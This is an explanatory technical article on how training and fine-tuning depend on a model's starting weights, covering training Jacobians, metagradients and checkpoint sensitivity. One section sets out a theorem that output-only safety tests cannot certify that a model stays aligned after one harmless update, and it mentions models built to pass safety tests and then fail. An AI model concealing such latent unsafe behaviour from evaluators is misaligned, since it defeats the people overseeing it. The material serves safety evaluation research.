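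Measuring each weight's change relative to the weight's size removes part of the problem, because a 10% change in either weight changes the output by 10% at both starts. Relative changes also explain the fifty-fold gap under the Adam-like step, which moves each weight by 0.01% at (1, 1) but moves b by 1% at (100, 0.01). Layer-normalized perturbations apply the same idea to whole layers.

But dividing by each weight's size fails when a weight is zero, and it corrects only for simple rescaling. *Hide & Seek* (Da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) argues that this is why earlier measures of sharpness, meaning how fast the loss rises around a trained model, predicted so little about transformers. An attention layer's output stays the same when one weight matrix is multiplied by any invertible matrix and another is adjusted to compensate, which can mix weights together as well as rescale them. The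 paper proposes a measure that treats all sets of weights related by these changes as one point, and finds that it correlates better with how transformers perform on new data.

That solution works for questions about what a finished model computes, but it is less useful for predicting fine-tuning. A measure that ignores differences between equivalent weights gives (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) the same score, although one gradient step changes the second model's output 5,000 times as much as the first's. A forecast of fine-tuning must account for how the weights are scaled and which optimizer will update them.

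### What output tests cannot certify

Bakman and colleagues use this freedom to prove a theorem about safety testing. They start from a list of forbidden pairs of inputs and outputs, such as a request for help building a bomb and an answer that provides it. They call a model aligned if it produces none of these pairs, and robustly aligned for a given dataset if it still produces none after one gradient step on that data, for every step size.

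The theorem holds for any non-empty list of forbidden pairs and any non-empty dataset, however harmless. It shows that a model aligned before the step may not be aligned after it, and that no test based only on the model's answers can certify robust alignment, even with unlimited queries.

The proof uses a larger version of the abx model. The last part of the network is a product of two matrices, W₂W₁. For any invertible matrix A, replacing them with W₂A and A⁻¹W₁ leaves the product unchanged but changes the gradients. Bakman and colleagues show that for any forbidden pair, some choice of A makes the model produce that pair after a single training step. A tester who sees only the model's answers cannot tell whether it has the original weights or the altered ones.

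The formal version depends on several assumptions:

- The loss is the squared error on a single-number output, and training consists of one step of plain gradient descent.
- The step updates only the last two linear layers, with at least two hidden units between them, and leaves the rest of the network frozen.
- The model is a simple feed-forward network that closely approximates the original one, which need not have that form.
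- The model makes some error on the update data. The sum of the training inputs, each weighted by its error, must not be orthogonal to the forbidden input, and the first of the two layers must not map these two vectors onto the same line.

Bakman and colleagues say the construction extends to other differentiable losses, but they write out the proof only for squared error. The proof does not cover Adam or longer training. Requiring safety at every step size is also strict, though the proof doesn't rely on unusually large steps, since a suitable A exists for any step size fixed in advance. Researchers have also built language models that pass safety tests and then fail them after one harmless update.

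Bakman and colleagues conclude that certification has to examine the weights, the update rule or the model's behaviour after the update. Testing again after each update is the simplest of these, and it is how evaluation already works when a developer releases models one version at a time. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes government institutes as testing a "fixed object", with results that stay valid until the next update. The institutes have no fixed object to test when a model keeps learning while people use it.

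### Whether ordinary training produces such models

The theorem proves that fragile equivalents exist, but not that they occur in practice. *LLM misalignment can be one gradient step away*, a post by one of the researchers, calls the theorems "existence results" and describes such models as unlikely to arise from benign training. The full paper leaves the question open but suggests that milder forms, such as misalignment after several harmless updates, may occur naturally.

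The abx model gives a reason to agree. With very small gradient steps, a² and b² change at the same rate, so a² − b² stays constant. (Zhao and colleagues review such conserved quantities.) Training that starts near a = b therefore can't reach (100, 0.01), where the difference is about 10,000. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight at each step, reduces the imbalance further. Smaller steps also require more extreme starting weights. Finishing the example in one step of size 0.000001 would require weights near (1,000, 0.001). But Adam and large gradient steps don't preserve a² − b² exactly, so this argument suggests that extreme imbalance is less likely in a language model but doesn't rule it out.

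Measurements on two ordinary models are consistent with this. Bakman and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B a single gradient step on each of four sets of harmless examples, then scored their answers to the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test. Llama gave safe answers 97.5% of the time before the step and between 97.3% and 98.7% afterwards. Mistral started at 85.2% and ended between 78.6% and 85.1%. Its largest drop, almost seven points, is noticeable but far smaller than the collapse that the theorem allows. Fine-tuning usually takes many more steps, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of a full run.

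Milder differences between equivalent starts arise in everyday practice, for example in low-rank adapters. An adapter learns a correction BA, the product of two matrices, and developers want this product to be zero at first so that fine-tuning begins exactly at the original model. They can set either matrix to zero and fill the other with random numbers. If both were zero, the adapter would never learn anything, because each matrix's gradient depends on the other, as in the abx model.

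*The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (Hayou, Ghosh and Yu, 2024) compared the two choices on RoBERTa-large, an older language model, using MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Starting with B at zero gave a best accuracy of 90.69%, at a learning rate of 0.00008. Starting with A at zero gave 89.47%, and the best learning rate was eight times smaller. On an easier task the best learning rates were the same, though the accuracies still differed. A theoretical analysis in *Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) also favours starting with B at zero when training with Adam. These results concern accuracy and do not imply a safety effect of the same size, but they do involve starting models with identical outputs and an ordinary optimizer.

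Although the theorem rules out a guarantee, safety scores before an update may still predict scores after it among models from one well-understood training pipeline. Researchers can check this by fine-tuning a sample of those models. A developer who downloads a model of unknown origin can't assume that it came from ordinary training, and so has more reason to run the planned fine-tuning and test the result.

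## The training Jacobian in small networks

Fine-tuning and testing two starting checkpoints shows how training affects one particular difference between them. The training Jacobian covers every small difference at once, but researchers can compute it in full only for small networks. In December 2024, Belrose and Scherlis, of the research group EleutherAI, published a full analysis of a network that learns to read handwritten digits. The network starts from random weights, so their results concern training from scratch.

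### From a ball to an ellipsoid

All the starting weights within a small distance ε of some point form a ball, with as many dimensions as the network has weights. If the ball is small enough for the Jacobian's predictions to hold, training from every point in it produces final weights that fill an ellipsoid. The Jacobian's singular value decomposition gives the ellipsoid's shape. It finds a set of perpendicular directions at the start, called right singular vectors, and pairs each with a direction at the end, called a left singular vector. For a right singular vector v, its partner u and their singular value σ,

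J × v = σ × u

A change of length ε along v becomes a change of length σε along u. The ellipsoid's axes therefore lie along the left singular vectors, and each extends σε from the centre.

Training leaves a change along v as it was only if σ is 1 and u is the same direction as v. A singular value of 1 isn't enough by itself, because a rotation's singular values are all 1, yet it can turn a change in one weight into a change in another.

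Belrose and Scherlis illustrate this with a quadratic loss, whose Hessian H is the same everywhere. Under gradient flow for a time t, the training Jacobian is

J = exp(−Ht)

Along a direction with curvature h, this matrix multiplies any difference between two runs by e^(−ht). The two-weight model from the earlier sections has a loss of this kind, with curvature 2 in one direction and 0 in the other.

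| Time t | Factor in the curved direction | Factor in the flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 1 |

By t = 3, a circle of starting points with radius 0.01 has narrowed to a sliver. It still extends 0.01 from its centre in the flat direction, but only 0.000025 in the curved direction.

In directions with positive curvature, the factor approaches zero and the final weights stop depending on the start. The Hessians of deep networks have many eigenvalues at or near zero, so some directions should keep a factor close to 1. Belrose and Scherlis therefore propose the rank of J − I as a measure of the "dimensionality" of training, the number of independent directions that training affects, which is 1 in the two-weight model.

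### The network and the calculation

The network takes a 64-pixel image, passes it through one hidden layer of 64 units and gives a probability for each of the ten digits. Its 4,810 parameters are 4,096 weights from pixels to hidden units, 640 weights from hidden units to outputs and 74 biases. Belrose and Scherlis trained it on the UCI digits dataset for 25 epochs, until the training loss was close to zero. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which adds a running average of past gradients to each step.

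The researchers computed the Jacobian by forward-mode automatic differentiation, which updates the derivatives alongside the weights. At each training step, the software multiplies the running product by that step's matrix and keeps only the result, so memory use doesn't grow with the length of the run. Memory use does grow with the square of the number of weights. Computing the Jacobian one row at a time avoids this, but then memory use grows with the number of training steps.

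### Amplified, unchanged and shrunk directions

The singular values fall into three groups.

| Directions | Name in the paper | Approximate number | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified | Chaotic | 500 | Above 1, some by orders of magnitude |
| Unchanged | Bulk | 3,000 | Extremely close to 1 |
| Shrunk | Stable | 750 | Below 1 |

The groups have no sharp boundaries, and the rounded counts add up to less than 4,810.

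The unchanged directions make up nearly two-thirds of the total. Their left and right singular vectors are almost identical, so small changes to the starting weights along them pass through training intact. Training also moves the weights very little along these directions, so the finished network roughly keeps its random starting values there.

In the amplified directions, the left and right singular vectors differ, but their cosine similarity is above 0.6. Two random directions in a space this large typically have a similarity of about 0.01. So when training amplifies a change to the starting weights, the result still points partly in the original direction.

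Training amplifies only about a tenth of the directions, but this affects almost any random change to the starting weights, because about a tenth of the change's squared length lies in those directions. If training multiplied that part of the change by 100, the whole change would grow to about 32 times its original length. Changes that are not random can behave differently, so Kwok and colleagues test both random changes and changes that imitate one extra training step on another batch.

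The unchanged group also depends less on the choice of units than the other two. In the previous section, recording w₁ in smaller units raised the two-weight model's largest singular value from 1 to about 50. The same change to the weights still passes through training intact, written as (1, −1) in the original units and (100, −1) in the new ones. A researcher who used different units could therefore count a different number of amplified directions but would still find the same changes passing through intact.

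In research on the Hessian, "bulk" has almost the opposite meaning. It refers to everything outside the few directions of highest curvature. *BSFA* (2025), a paper on speeding up training, reports that learning happens in this bulk, since updates confined to it still reduce the loss.

### How far the predictions hold

Belrose and Scherlis checked how small a change must be for the Jacobian to predict its effect. They moved the starting weights along a singular vector by distances from 0.001 to 1,000, retrained the network each time and compared the results with the prediction.

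Along a randomly chosen unchanged direction, the prediction held over the whole range, and the change stayed almost entirely in its original direction. A change of 1,000 is very large for this network. If each starting weight had a typical size of 1/8, a common choice for units with 64 inputs, the full list of weights would have a length of only about 9.

Along the most amplified direction, the Jacobian's prediction failed once the change to the starting weights reached a size between 0.1 and 1. Above 1, most of the resulting change pointed in directions that the Jacobian had not predicted. The Jacobian is therefore more reliable in directions that training leaves unchanged than in those where a change to the starting weights has the largest effect.

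### Where the unchanged directions come from

Some directions stay unchanged because they correspond to weights from pixels that are blank in every training image. The gradient for a weight that connects a pixel to a hidden unit is the pixel's brightness times an error signal, so for these pixels it is always zero and the weights never move. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, use a network of the same size on the same dataset and find several pixels that are blank in every validation image.

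A pixel that is blank throughout training accounts for 64 unchanged directions, one for each hidden unit. Blank pixels could explain all 3,000 only if about 47 of the 64 pixels were blank, so there must be other causes. If two pixels always have the same brightness, for instance, the network's output doesn't change when one pixel's weights rise and the other's fall by the same amount. With plain gradient steps, the weights into each hidden unit can move only along combinations of the training images, so the weights matching any pattern of pixels that never varies in the data stay where they started.

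White noise has no such gaps, because every pixel varies independently. When Belrose and Scherlis replaced the digits with white noise, very few singular values were close to 1.

They also compared the training Jacobian with the parameter-function Jacobian, which records how much each output on each image changes when each weight changes. It describes a single set of weights and involves no training. They computed it for a randomly initialized network, using the log-probabilities of the ten digits as outputs. On the test images, 597 of its singular values were extremely small, so changing the weights in the corresponding directions had almost no effect on the outputs. On white noise, only 65 singular values were that small.

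The network's design implies 65 directions that leave the output probabilities unchanged for every input. Adding the same amount to a hidden unit's connections to all ten outputs raises all ten scores equally, which doesn't affect the probabilities. The 64 hidden units give 64 such directions, and the output biases give one more. The other 532 directions depend on the digits data, and eight blank pixels would account for 512 of them.

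The directions with the least effect on the test images overlapped strongly with the ones that training left unchanged, while those with the least effect on white noise overlapped with them no more than a random subspace would. Researchers could therefore use the images and the starting weights to identify part of the unchanged subspace before training, but not all of it, since 597 directions are far fewer than 3,000.

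The unchanged subspace depends little on the random seed or the labels. Belrose and Scherlis compared runs from two random starts, and two runs from the same start, one with shuffled labels. They measured overlap by the average cosine of the angles between the subspaces. Any two 3,000-dimensional subspaces of a 4,810-dimensional space share at least 1,190 dimensions, but in both comparisons the overlap was much greater than between random subspaces of the same size. Blank pixels would produce this pattern, because they stay blank when the seed or the labels change.

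In a final test, they let SGD move only within particular subspaces. It made no progress along the unchanged directions, but along the others the network learned essentially as well as in ordinary training.

### Behaviour far from the training data

The result most relevant to safety is about inputs unlike the training data. Belrose and Scherlis moved the trained network's weights a distance of 1 along each singular vector and measured how much its predicted probabilities shifted. On ordinary test images, moving along the unchanged directions had almost no effect, while moving along the amplified and shrunk directions had a noticeable effect. On white noise, all three groups of directions had effects of about the same size. On digits with inverted colours, the unchanged directions also had a far larger effect than on the test images.

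The blank pixels help explain how the network behaves on inverted images. Inverting an image makes pixels that were blank throughout training fully bright, so the network uses the 64 weights attached to each one. Training never adjusted those weights, so they still have their random starting values. Two networks trained from different seeds could therefore disagree on inverted digits even if they agree on all the original test digits.

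This experiment applied the change after training, so on its own it does not measure sensitivity to the starting weights. This hardly matters for the unchanged directions, because a change made before training becomes the same change afterwards. In the amplified directions, however, a starting change of length 1 could grow many times longer during training, so these measurements may greatly understate its effect.

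### Do traces of the start survive in larger models?

These findings suggest the broader hypothesis that a starting checkpoint's influence survives on inputs that the later training data do not cover. Fine-tuning might then preserve refusals that the developer wants to keep, or a hidden flaw that never shows up on the fine-tuning data. The digits experiment is weak evidence for either possibility. It used a tiny network with random starting weights, its unusual inputs were noise and inverted images, and Belrose and Scherlis did not measure safety behaviour.

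They repeated part of the analysis on a larger network, LeNet-5, which has 61,706 weights. They trained it with Adam for three epochs on MNIST, another set of handwritten digits. Its Jacobian has 3.8 billion entries, and computing the singular values alone took hundreds of CPU-days. Most of the singular values were again very close to 1. But they did not have time to compute the singular vectors, so the result doesn't show whether changes along the corresponding directions keep their direction as well as their length.

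A second difficulty is deciding which inputs count as uncovered. This depends on whether an input's output and the training example's output depend on the same combinations of weights. In the two-weight model, training on (1, 1) moves the weights from (1, 0) to (2, 1). The output on (10, 10) rises from 10 to 30, while the output on (1, −1) stays at 1, even though (1, −1) is much closer to the training example.

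Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove a related result for fine-tuning on a few examples. Their overlap γ measures how much the weight directions that affect outputs on the fine-tuning examples overlap with those that affect outputs on some other set of inputs. The average squared change in outputs on those other inputs is at least proportional to γ² times the squared error that fine-tuning has to correct. The proof assumes a squared-error loss, gradient descent and small weight changes, and the bound weakens as the number of examples grows. In their experiments on linear and simple non-linear models, the overlap predicted these side effects, but the distance between inputs did not.

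If a language model uses many of the same weights for harmless and harmful requests, fine-tuning on harmless data alone may change how it responds to harmful ones. The starting checkpoint can still influence the outputs after such a change. Suppose the two-weight model starts from (1, 0) in one run and (1.1, 0) in another. On the input (1, 0), the outputs are 1 and 1.1 before training, and 2 and 2.05 afterwards. Training doubles the first output, but half of the original difference between the runs remains.

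The optimizer also changes how much the initial weights affect the trained network. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the size of an image classifier's random initial weights by a factor of 25. With plain SGD at a low learning rate, test accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 85.0%, even though every version fitted at least 99.5% of the training data. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 made almost no difference. With Adam, the gap between the best and worst initializations was only 4.3 percentage points, and with a standard SGD recipe that included weight decay, there was no gap. These scores are for ordinary test images, so the initial weights could still affect how the network handles unusual inputs, even when they no longer affect test accuracy.

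Weight decay can also erase traces of the starting weights in the unchanged directions, because it shrinks every weight whether or not the data provide a gradient. A pre-training run of 100,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, would shrink a weight that received no gradient to about 5% of its starting value. A fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.00001 and the same weight decay, would leave it at 99.9%. A starting checkpoint's influence is therefore much more likely to survive fine-tuning than a random start's influence is to survive pre-training.

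The random starting weights still have some influence on language models after training. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random token sequences to untrained transformers. One model with 1.2 billion weights predicted the same next token for up to 10.2% of the sequences, compared with about 0.002% if its predictions were spread evenly. With another seed, the model predicted a different token most often. The researchers found that these biases persist through training, and used them to tell apart models that differed only in their seed.

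A detectable preference can still be too small to affect whether a model refuses a request, and random tokens are as artificial as white-noise images. The jailbreak experiment by Chang and colleagues comes closer to a safety test. It found that the pre-training seed still affected which jailbreaks worked after identical safety training. But models from different seeds differ in everything they learned during pre-training, so the result does not show that the seed's influence survived in directions that training left unchanged.

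### From random starts to fine-tuning

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have computed the full training Jacobian of a fine-tuning run, so nobody has measured how many directions fine-tuning amplifies, or whether the directions that control refusals are among those it leaves unchanged.

Theory gives some reason to expect a large unchanged subspace. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) analyses a linear model in which fine-tuning changes the features only in the subspace spanned by the training data. Changing only some of the features can raise the error on new kinds of input.

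The setting that Awasthi and colleagues study allows a rough count of the directions in weight space that fine-tuning leaves unchanged. While a model responds almost linearly to changes in its weights, gradient descent can move the weights in at most one independent direction for each number the model outputs on the fine-tuning data. A hundred examples of 100 tokens each, with a vocabulary of 50,000, give 500 million output numbers. A model with 7 billion weights would then have at least 6.5 billion unchanged directions. Adam weakens this argument because it rescales each weight's gradient separately, which can push the weights in other directions. Even a large unchanged subspace would protect a model's refusals only if they depended mainly on the directions inside it.

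The finding about labels is also hard to transfer to language models. Belrose and Scherlis could shuffle the labels without changing the images because the two are separate. In ordinary language-model training, each token is a label when the model predicts it and part of the input when the model predicts the next one. Replacing refusals with harmful answers in the fine-tuning data would therefore change both the inputs and the labels.

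Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the training Jacobian could also be used to estimate how large a region of starting weights leads to a given trained behaviour, but they leave the calculation to future work. For fine-tuning, a similar estimate could show how many checkpoints near a tested one would stay safe after the same training.

The closest later work, *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), follows a random change to the weights through the derivatives of a few AdamW steps. This gives a sensitivity score for each checkpoint, but not the full set of singular values. The paper tests the scores on a language model with 77 million weights by changing a checkpoint slightly and training the changed and unchanged versions on the same batches. After 1,000 steps from a high-scoring checkpoint, the two versions' most likely next tokens differed in about 27%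 of cases, compared with 1% to 1.5% from a low-scoring checkpoint saved later in the same run. The average loss differed by at most 0.06 in either case, so it gave little sign of the differences in predictions.

Small changes to Adam's running averages had about as much effect as small changes to the weights. A Jacobian that covers only the weights, like the one for the digits network, would not include the effect of changes to the averages. This effect matters most when training resumes with a saved optimizer state. Fine-tuning runs that start with an empty optimizer state have no differences in their averages at first, although differences in their weights soon create them.

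## Estimating sensitivity in large language models

A model with a billion weights has a training Jacobian with 10¹⁸ entries. Storing them as 32-bit numbers would take four million terabytes, and including Adam's two running averages would make the matrix nine times larger. Developers usually only want to know how one change to the starting checkpoint would affect the finished model, or which changes would affect one safety score. Answering either question takes about as much computing as a few training runs.

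### One direction or one score at a time

Each plain gradient step turns a small difference d between two runs into d − η(Hd). Software can compute the product Hd without building the Hessian H. Repeating this for every step gives J × d, the effect of one starting change on all the final weights. Belrose and Scherlis used this method, forward-mode differentiation, on the digits network, but for 4,810 directions instead of one. It needs little memory because, as *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) explains, the software can discard each intermediate result once the calculations that use it have finished. Computing the full Jacobian J would take one such pass for every weight.

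Reverse mode starts at the end of the run with s, the gradient of a score with respect to the final weights, and carries it backwards to get s × J. The result lists how much the score would change per unit of change in each starting weight. A forward-mode pass gives one column of a Jacobian and a reverse-mode pass gives one row, as *Scalable Levenberg-Marquardt Training Framework for Deep Learning* (2026) notes. Only reverse mode has to store intermediate results.

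In the two-weight model from the earlier sections, the training Jacobian has rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½). For a change to the first starting weight alone, d = (1, 0) and the forward product is (½, −½). If the score is the output on the untrained input (1, −1), then s = (1, −1) and the reverse product is also (1, −1), so raising the first starting weight by 0.1 raises the score by 0.1. If the score is instead the output on the training input (1, 1), the reverse product is (0, 0), because training removes the starting weights' effect on that output.

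Researchers can also avoid derivatives by training twice, once from the original checkpoint and once from a slightly changed one, and dividing the difference in scores by the size of the change. This finite-difference method works for any score, including a count of refusals. The size of the change is hard to choose because a large change can go beyond the range where the effect is proportional to it, and the effect of a small one can be lost to rounding error.

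| Method | What it measures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Forward mode | Effect of one starting change on every final weight | Extra derivative work at each training step |
| Reverse mode | Effect of every starting weight on one score | Going back through the whole run |
| Finite differences | Effect of one actual change on any measure | One more training run per change |

Testing a few random changes can miss a dangerous direction. Suppose training amplifies one of a billion directions a thousandfold and leaves the rest unchanged. A random change has only a tiny component along the amplified direction, so training would typically lengthen it by 0.05%. To find the amplified direction, a researcher can send a change forward through training, send the result backward, rescale it and repeat. Each round turns the change further towards the direction training amplifies most.

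*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic et al., 2026) combines forward and reverse passes to study how training examples, rather than starting weights, affect a model. The paper notes that one reverse pass can compute the gradient of any weighted sum of scores. A developer could therefore get the gradient of an average refusal score over 1,000 prompts in one pass, but would need 1,000 passes to get a separate gradient for each prompt.

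### Running training backwards

Reverse mode needs the states of a training run in order from last to first. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* introduces REPLAY, an algorithm for retrieving them in that order. The paper defines a metagradient as the gradient of a trained model's score with respect to some part of the training setup, and uses metagradients to choose training data and learning rates.

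The state after t steps contains the weights and, with Adam, the running averages. Let a_t be the gradient of the final score with respect to that state. REPLAY first computes a_T, an ordinary gradient at the end of training, and then moves back one step at a time:

a_t = a_{t+1} × (Jacobian of the step from state t to state t + 1)

The software holds a_{t+1} fixed, takes its dot product with the state that the step produces, and differentiates the result with respect to the state before the step. This avoids building the step's Jacobian.

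If the score in the two-weight model is the output on (1, 0), then a_T = (1, 0). With a step size of 0.25, the gradient is (0.75, −0.25) one step back and (0.625, −0.375) two steps back. Over more steps, it approaches (0.5, −0.5), the first row of the training Jacobian.

Storage is the main obstacle. Ordinary automatic differentiation would keep every intermediate result of training, which takes terabytes even for a network that classifies MNIST digits. Keeping only the state at each step takes less space, but with a billion weights and Adam, each state holds three billion numbers, or 12 GB in 32-bit format. Storing 1,000 steps would therefore take 12 TB.

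REPLAY keeps a few states and recomputes the others as needed. In a run with 16 states, numbered 0 to 15, the algorithm trains once and saves states 0, 4, 8 and 12. It then restarts from state 12, recovers states 13, 14 and 15, works backwards through them and deletes them. It does the same from state 8, then 4, then 0, and never holds more than eight states. For longer runs, it divides each segment into smaller segments. With k segments at each level, a run of T steps needs about k × log_k(T) stored states and 1 + log_k(T) passes through training. The storage and compute requirements for a billion-weight model and about 1,000 steps are as follows.

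| Method | Stored states | Storage | Passes through training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every state | 1,024 | 12 TB | 1 |
| REPLAY with k = 2 | 20 | 240 GB | 11 |
| REPLAY with k = 32 | 64 | 770 GB | 3 |

The backward steps add to this, because each one differentiates through a gradient calculation and takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. The original implementation also needs 32-bit arithmetic and cannot use the specialised software that speeds up attention. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) estimates that, in practice, each score takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Training must also be deterministic, since a replayed state has to match the original.

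This is already practical for some fine-tuning runs. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) describe open-source software with a deterministic trainer and a variant of REPLAY whose computing time grows in proportion to the length of the run, while its disk use grows with the square root. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on 130 million tokens, using low-rank adapters, and computed how much each token contributed to the model's performance on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the 10% of tokens that contributed most raised the loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing random tokens.

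### The gradient of a refusal score

These papers use REPLAY to study training data and other settings, and the gradients a_t are intermediate results. But the recursion ends at a₀, the gradient of the final score with respect to the starting state. If fine-tuning starts with an empty optimizer state, only the part of a₀ that belongs to the weights matters. Call that part r. For another checkpoint whose weights differ from the first by a small amount d,

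score after fine-tuning from start + d ≈ score after fine-tuning from start + r · d

where r · d multiplies each weight's change by its entry in r and adds up the results.

The score could be the log-probability that the fine-tuned model answers a harmful request with a particular refusal. If r · d is −0.7, the same fine-tuning from the other checkpoint should give a model about half as likely to produce that refusal, because e^−0.7 is about 0.5. The length of r, like the Jacobian's singular values, depends on the units of the weights, but the prediction r · d does not, because a change of units that multiplies an entry of d divides the matching entry of r by the same factor.

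The probability of one fixed refusal is a narrow measure because a model can refuse in many ways. Quirke and colleagues' software can also handle behaviour that only a judge can score. The developer samples several responses to a prompt, and another language model scores each one. The software then weights the gradient of each response's log-probability by how far the response scored above or below the group's average. Fine-tuning on narrow bad examples can lead to broad harmful behaviour, known as emergent misalignment. According to Quirke and colleagues, earlier work used this method to trace emergent misalignment to the training data. Removing the examples the method identified reduced the misalignment at least as much as filtering with a leading classifier of harmful content.

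Low-rank adapters need an extra calculation because a₀ covers only the adapter's initial values. The frozen original weights still affect the training gradient at every step and the final model's answers. The full gradient of the final score with respect to these weights is their direct effect on the score plus a contribution from each training step. REPLAY can add up these contributions while it works backward through training, as it already does for training examples.

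### Metasmoothness

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* applied REPLAY to standard training and found that the metagradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful. Adam can cause infinite metagradients because it divides by √v, where v is its running average of squared gradients. The slope of √v is 1/(2√v), which is infinite when v is zero, as it is for a weight that has not yet received a gradient. The paper therefore adds a small constant under the square root. In its fine-tuning runs on metagradient-selected data, the constant is 10⁻⁷, which keeps the slope below about 1,600. Metagradients can also overflow when they are multiplied over many steps. If each step multiplied the gradient by 1.1, the result after 1,000 steps would exceed the largest 32-bit floating-point number.

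A finite gradient is still of little use if it changes completely between one setup and a slightly different one. Metasmoothness measures how fast it changes. Let f(z) be the final score for a setup z, which could be a set of starting weights, and let d be a direction and h a small number. Training from z, z + hd and z + 2hd gives the three values in the formula

|f(z + 2hd) − 2f(z + hd) + f(z)| / h²

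This is the difference between the slopes over the two halves of the interval, divided by h, so a smaller value means smoother training. It uses only the results of training runs, so errors in the metagradient calculation cannot affect it.

The double well from the earlier section shows how much the formula's value can vary. With h = 0.01 and training until t = 5, runs that start at 0, 0.01 and 0.02 end at 0, 0.829 and 0.948. The slope between neighbouring runs drops from 83 to 12, so the formula gives about 7,100. For starts at 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, it gives about 0.002.

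Such numbers are hard to interpret for a real network, so the paper also uses a score from −1 to 1, where higher means smoother. The score depends on whether each final weight moves in the same direction over both halves of the interval, and weights that move further count for more. Suppose one weight goes from 1.0 to 1.1 to 1.3, and another from 2.0 to 2.2 to 2.1. The first keeps its direction and moves 0.3 overall, while the second reverses and moves 0.1 overall, so the score is (0.3 − 0.1)/0.4 = 0.5. The score ignores changes in the size of the slope. In the double well, for example, the starts at 0, 0.01 and 0.02 score 1, even though the slope falls sevenfold.

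Widening an image classifier, placing its normalization layers before the activation functions instead of after them, and scaling down its final outputs made it smoother but slightly less accurate. To fine-tune the language model Gemma-2B, the researchers chose the learning rate and the Adam optimizer's extra constant together. Training became less smooth when the learning rate was much higher or lower than the chosen value, or when the constant was much larger.

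A metagradient from a modified recipe may not apply to the standard one. In one experiment, corrupted training images designed with metagradients lowered the smoother classifier's accuracy by 14 percentage points and a standard classifier's by 10, so most of the effect carried over.

Sensitivity appears to be easier to estimate for fine-tuning than for training from scratch. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of pre-training were enough to make later training smooth. When they removed a random 1% of the examples from an instruction-tuning run on Gemma-2B, the losses their metagradients predicted correlated at 0.97 with those of retrained models. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 92 million weights from a fixed checkpoint and found correlations above 0.99, even with 5% of the examples removed. For an image classifier they trained from scratch, the correlation was 0.91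 with 1% removed and 0.78 with 5%, although the two experiments also differed in data, optimizer and architecture.

These tests changed the training data, not the starting checkpoint. However, if an example is removed from the first batch, the second step starts from slightly different weights. The accurate predictions are therefore indirect evidence that fine-tuning can respond smoothly to small changes in its starting weights. The predictions became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data.

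### A sensitivity score for individual checkpoints

A developer with hundreds of checkpoints may want a cheaper measure that doesn't need a whole training run for each. Liu and colleagues calculate their sensitivity score from a single checkpoint and batch. They treat the state as the weights θ plus Adam's two moments, m and v, which are its running averages of gradients and squared gradients. A small difference between two states then has three parts, q_θ, q_m and q_v. One AdamW step updates them as follows, with all products except H × q_θ taken weight by weight:

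c = H × q_θ

new q_m = β₁q_m + (1 − β₁)c

new q_v = β₂q_v + 2(1 − β₂)gc

q_u = (new q_m) / (√v + ε) − m(new q_v) / (2√v(√v + ε)²)

new q_θ = (1 − ηλ)q_θ − ηq_u

g is the gradient, c is the change in the gradient, λ is the weight decay, and u = m/(√v + ε) is the direction in which Adam moves the weights. β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the running averages m and v change, and ε prevents division by zero. The line for q_u uses the values of m and v after the step. These formulas leave out Adam's correction for starting the averages at zero.

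A difference in the weights changes the gradient, which changes both averages. These change the next update, and so the weights again. A difference in m or v alone can start the same process. The effect is strongest where past gradients were small. If a weight's gradients have typically been about 10⁻⁵, a change of 10⁻⁶ in m changes u by about 0.1, a tenth of a normal update, whereas with gradients of about 10⁻³ it changes u by only 0.001.

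The three parts have different units, so adding their lengths would be misleading. Doubling the loss doubles m and quadruples v, for example, but barely affects what Adam does. Liu and colleagues instead measure relative changes in each tensor, a block of weights such as one matrix:

N² = average over tensors of (|q_θ|/|θ|)² + (|q_u|/|u|)² + |q_ρ|²

The bars stand for root-mean-square size, and ρ is the logarithm of √v + ε, so q_ρ is the fractional change in Adam's scaling. Averaging over tensors prevents the largest one from dominating. This norm accounts for the overall size of each matrix, but rescaling individual units within a matrix can still change the norm even when the model's function stays the same.

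The calculation starts with a random change to the weights and no change to the averages. It applies the update rule three times using the same batch, and rescales the difference after each application so that N is 1 again. The score is

score = ln(N after the last application, before rescaling) / 3

A score of 1.116 means the last application multiplied N by about 28, and a score of 0.163 means it multiplied N by about 1.6. The formula resembles the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, but it counts only the last application and keeps the weights, gradient and curvature fixed at their values in the checkpoint, so Liu and colleagues use it only to rank checkpoints. On their graphics card, computing the score took as long as 14 training steps and used twice the memory.

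### Results on a small language model

Liu and colleagues pre-trained their 76.8-million-weight language model for 5,000 steps, scored ten of its checkpoints and ran the paired comparison from the previous section at each one. The runs in each comparison continued pre-training on web text. The researchers measured loss, predictions, generated text and answers to multiple-choice questions about common sense and elementary science, but did not measure refusals or other safety behaviour.

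The scores ranged from 0.163 at step 4,000 to 1.116 at step 2,000. The two checkpoints responded very differently to small changes.

| Measure | From step 2,000 | From step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative difference between updates after 200 steps | 0.960 | 0.039 |
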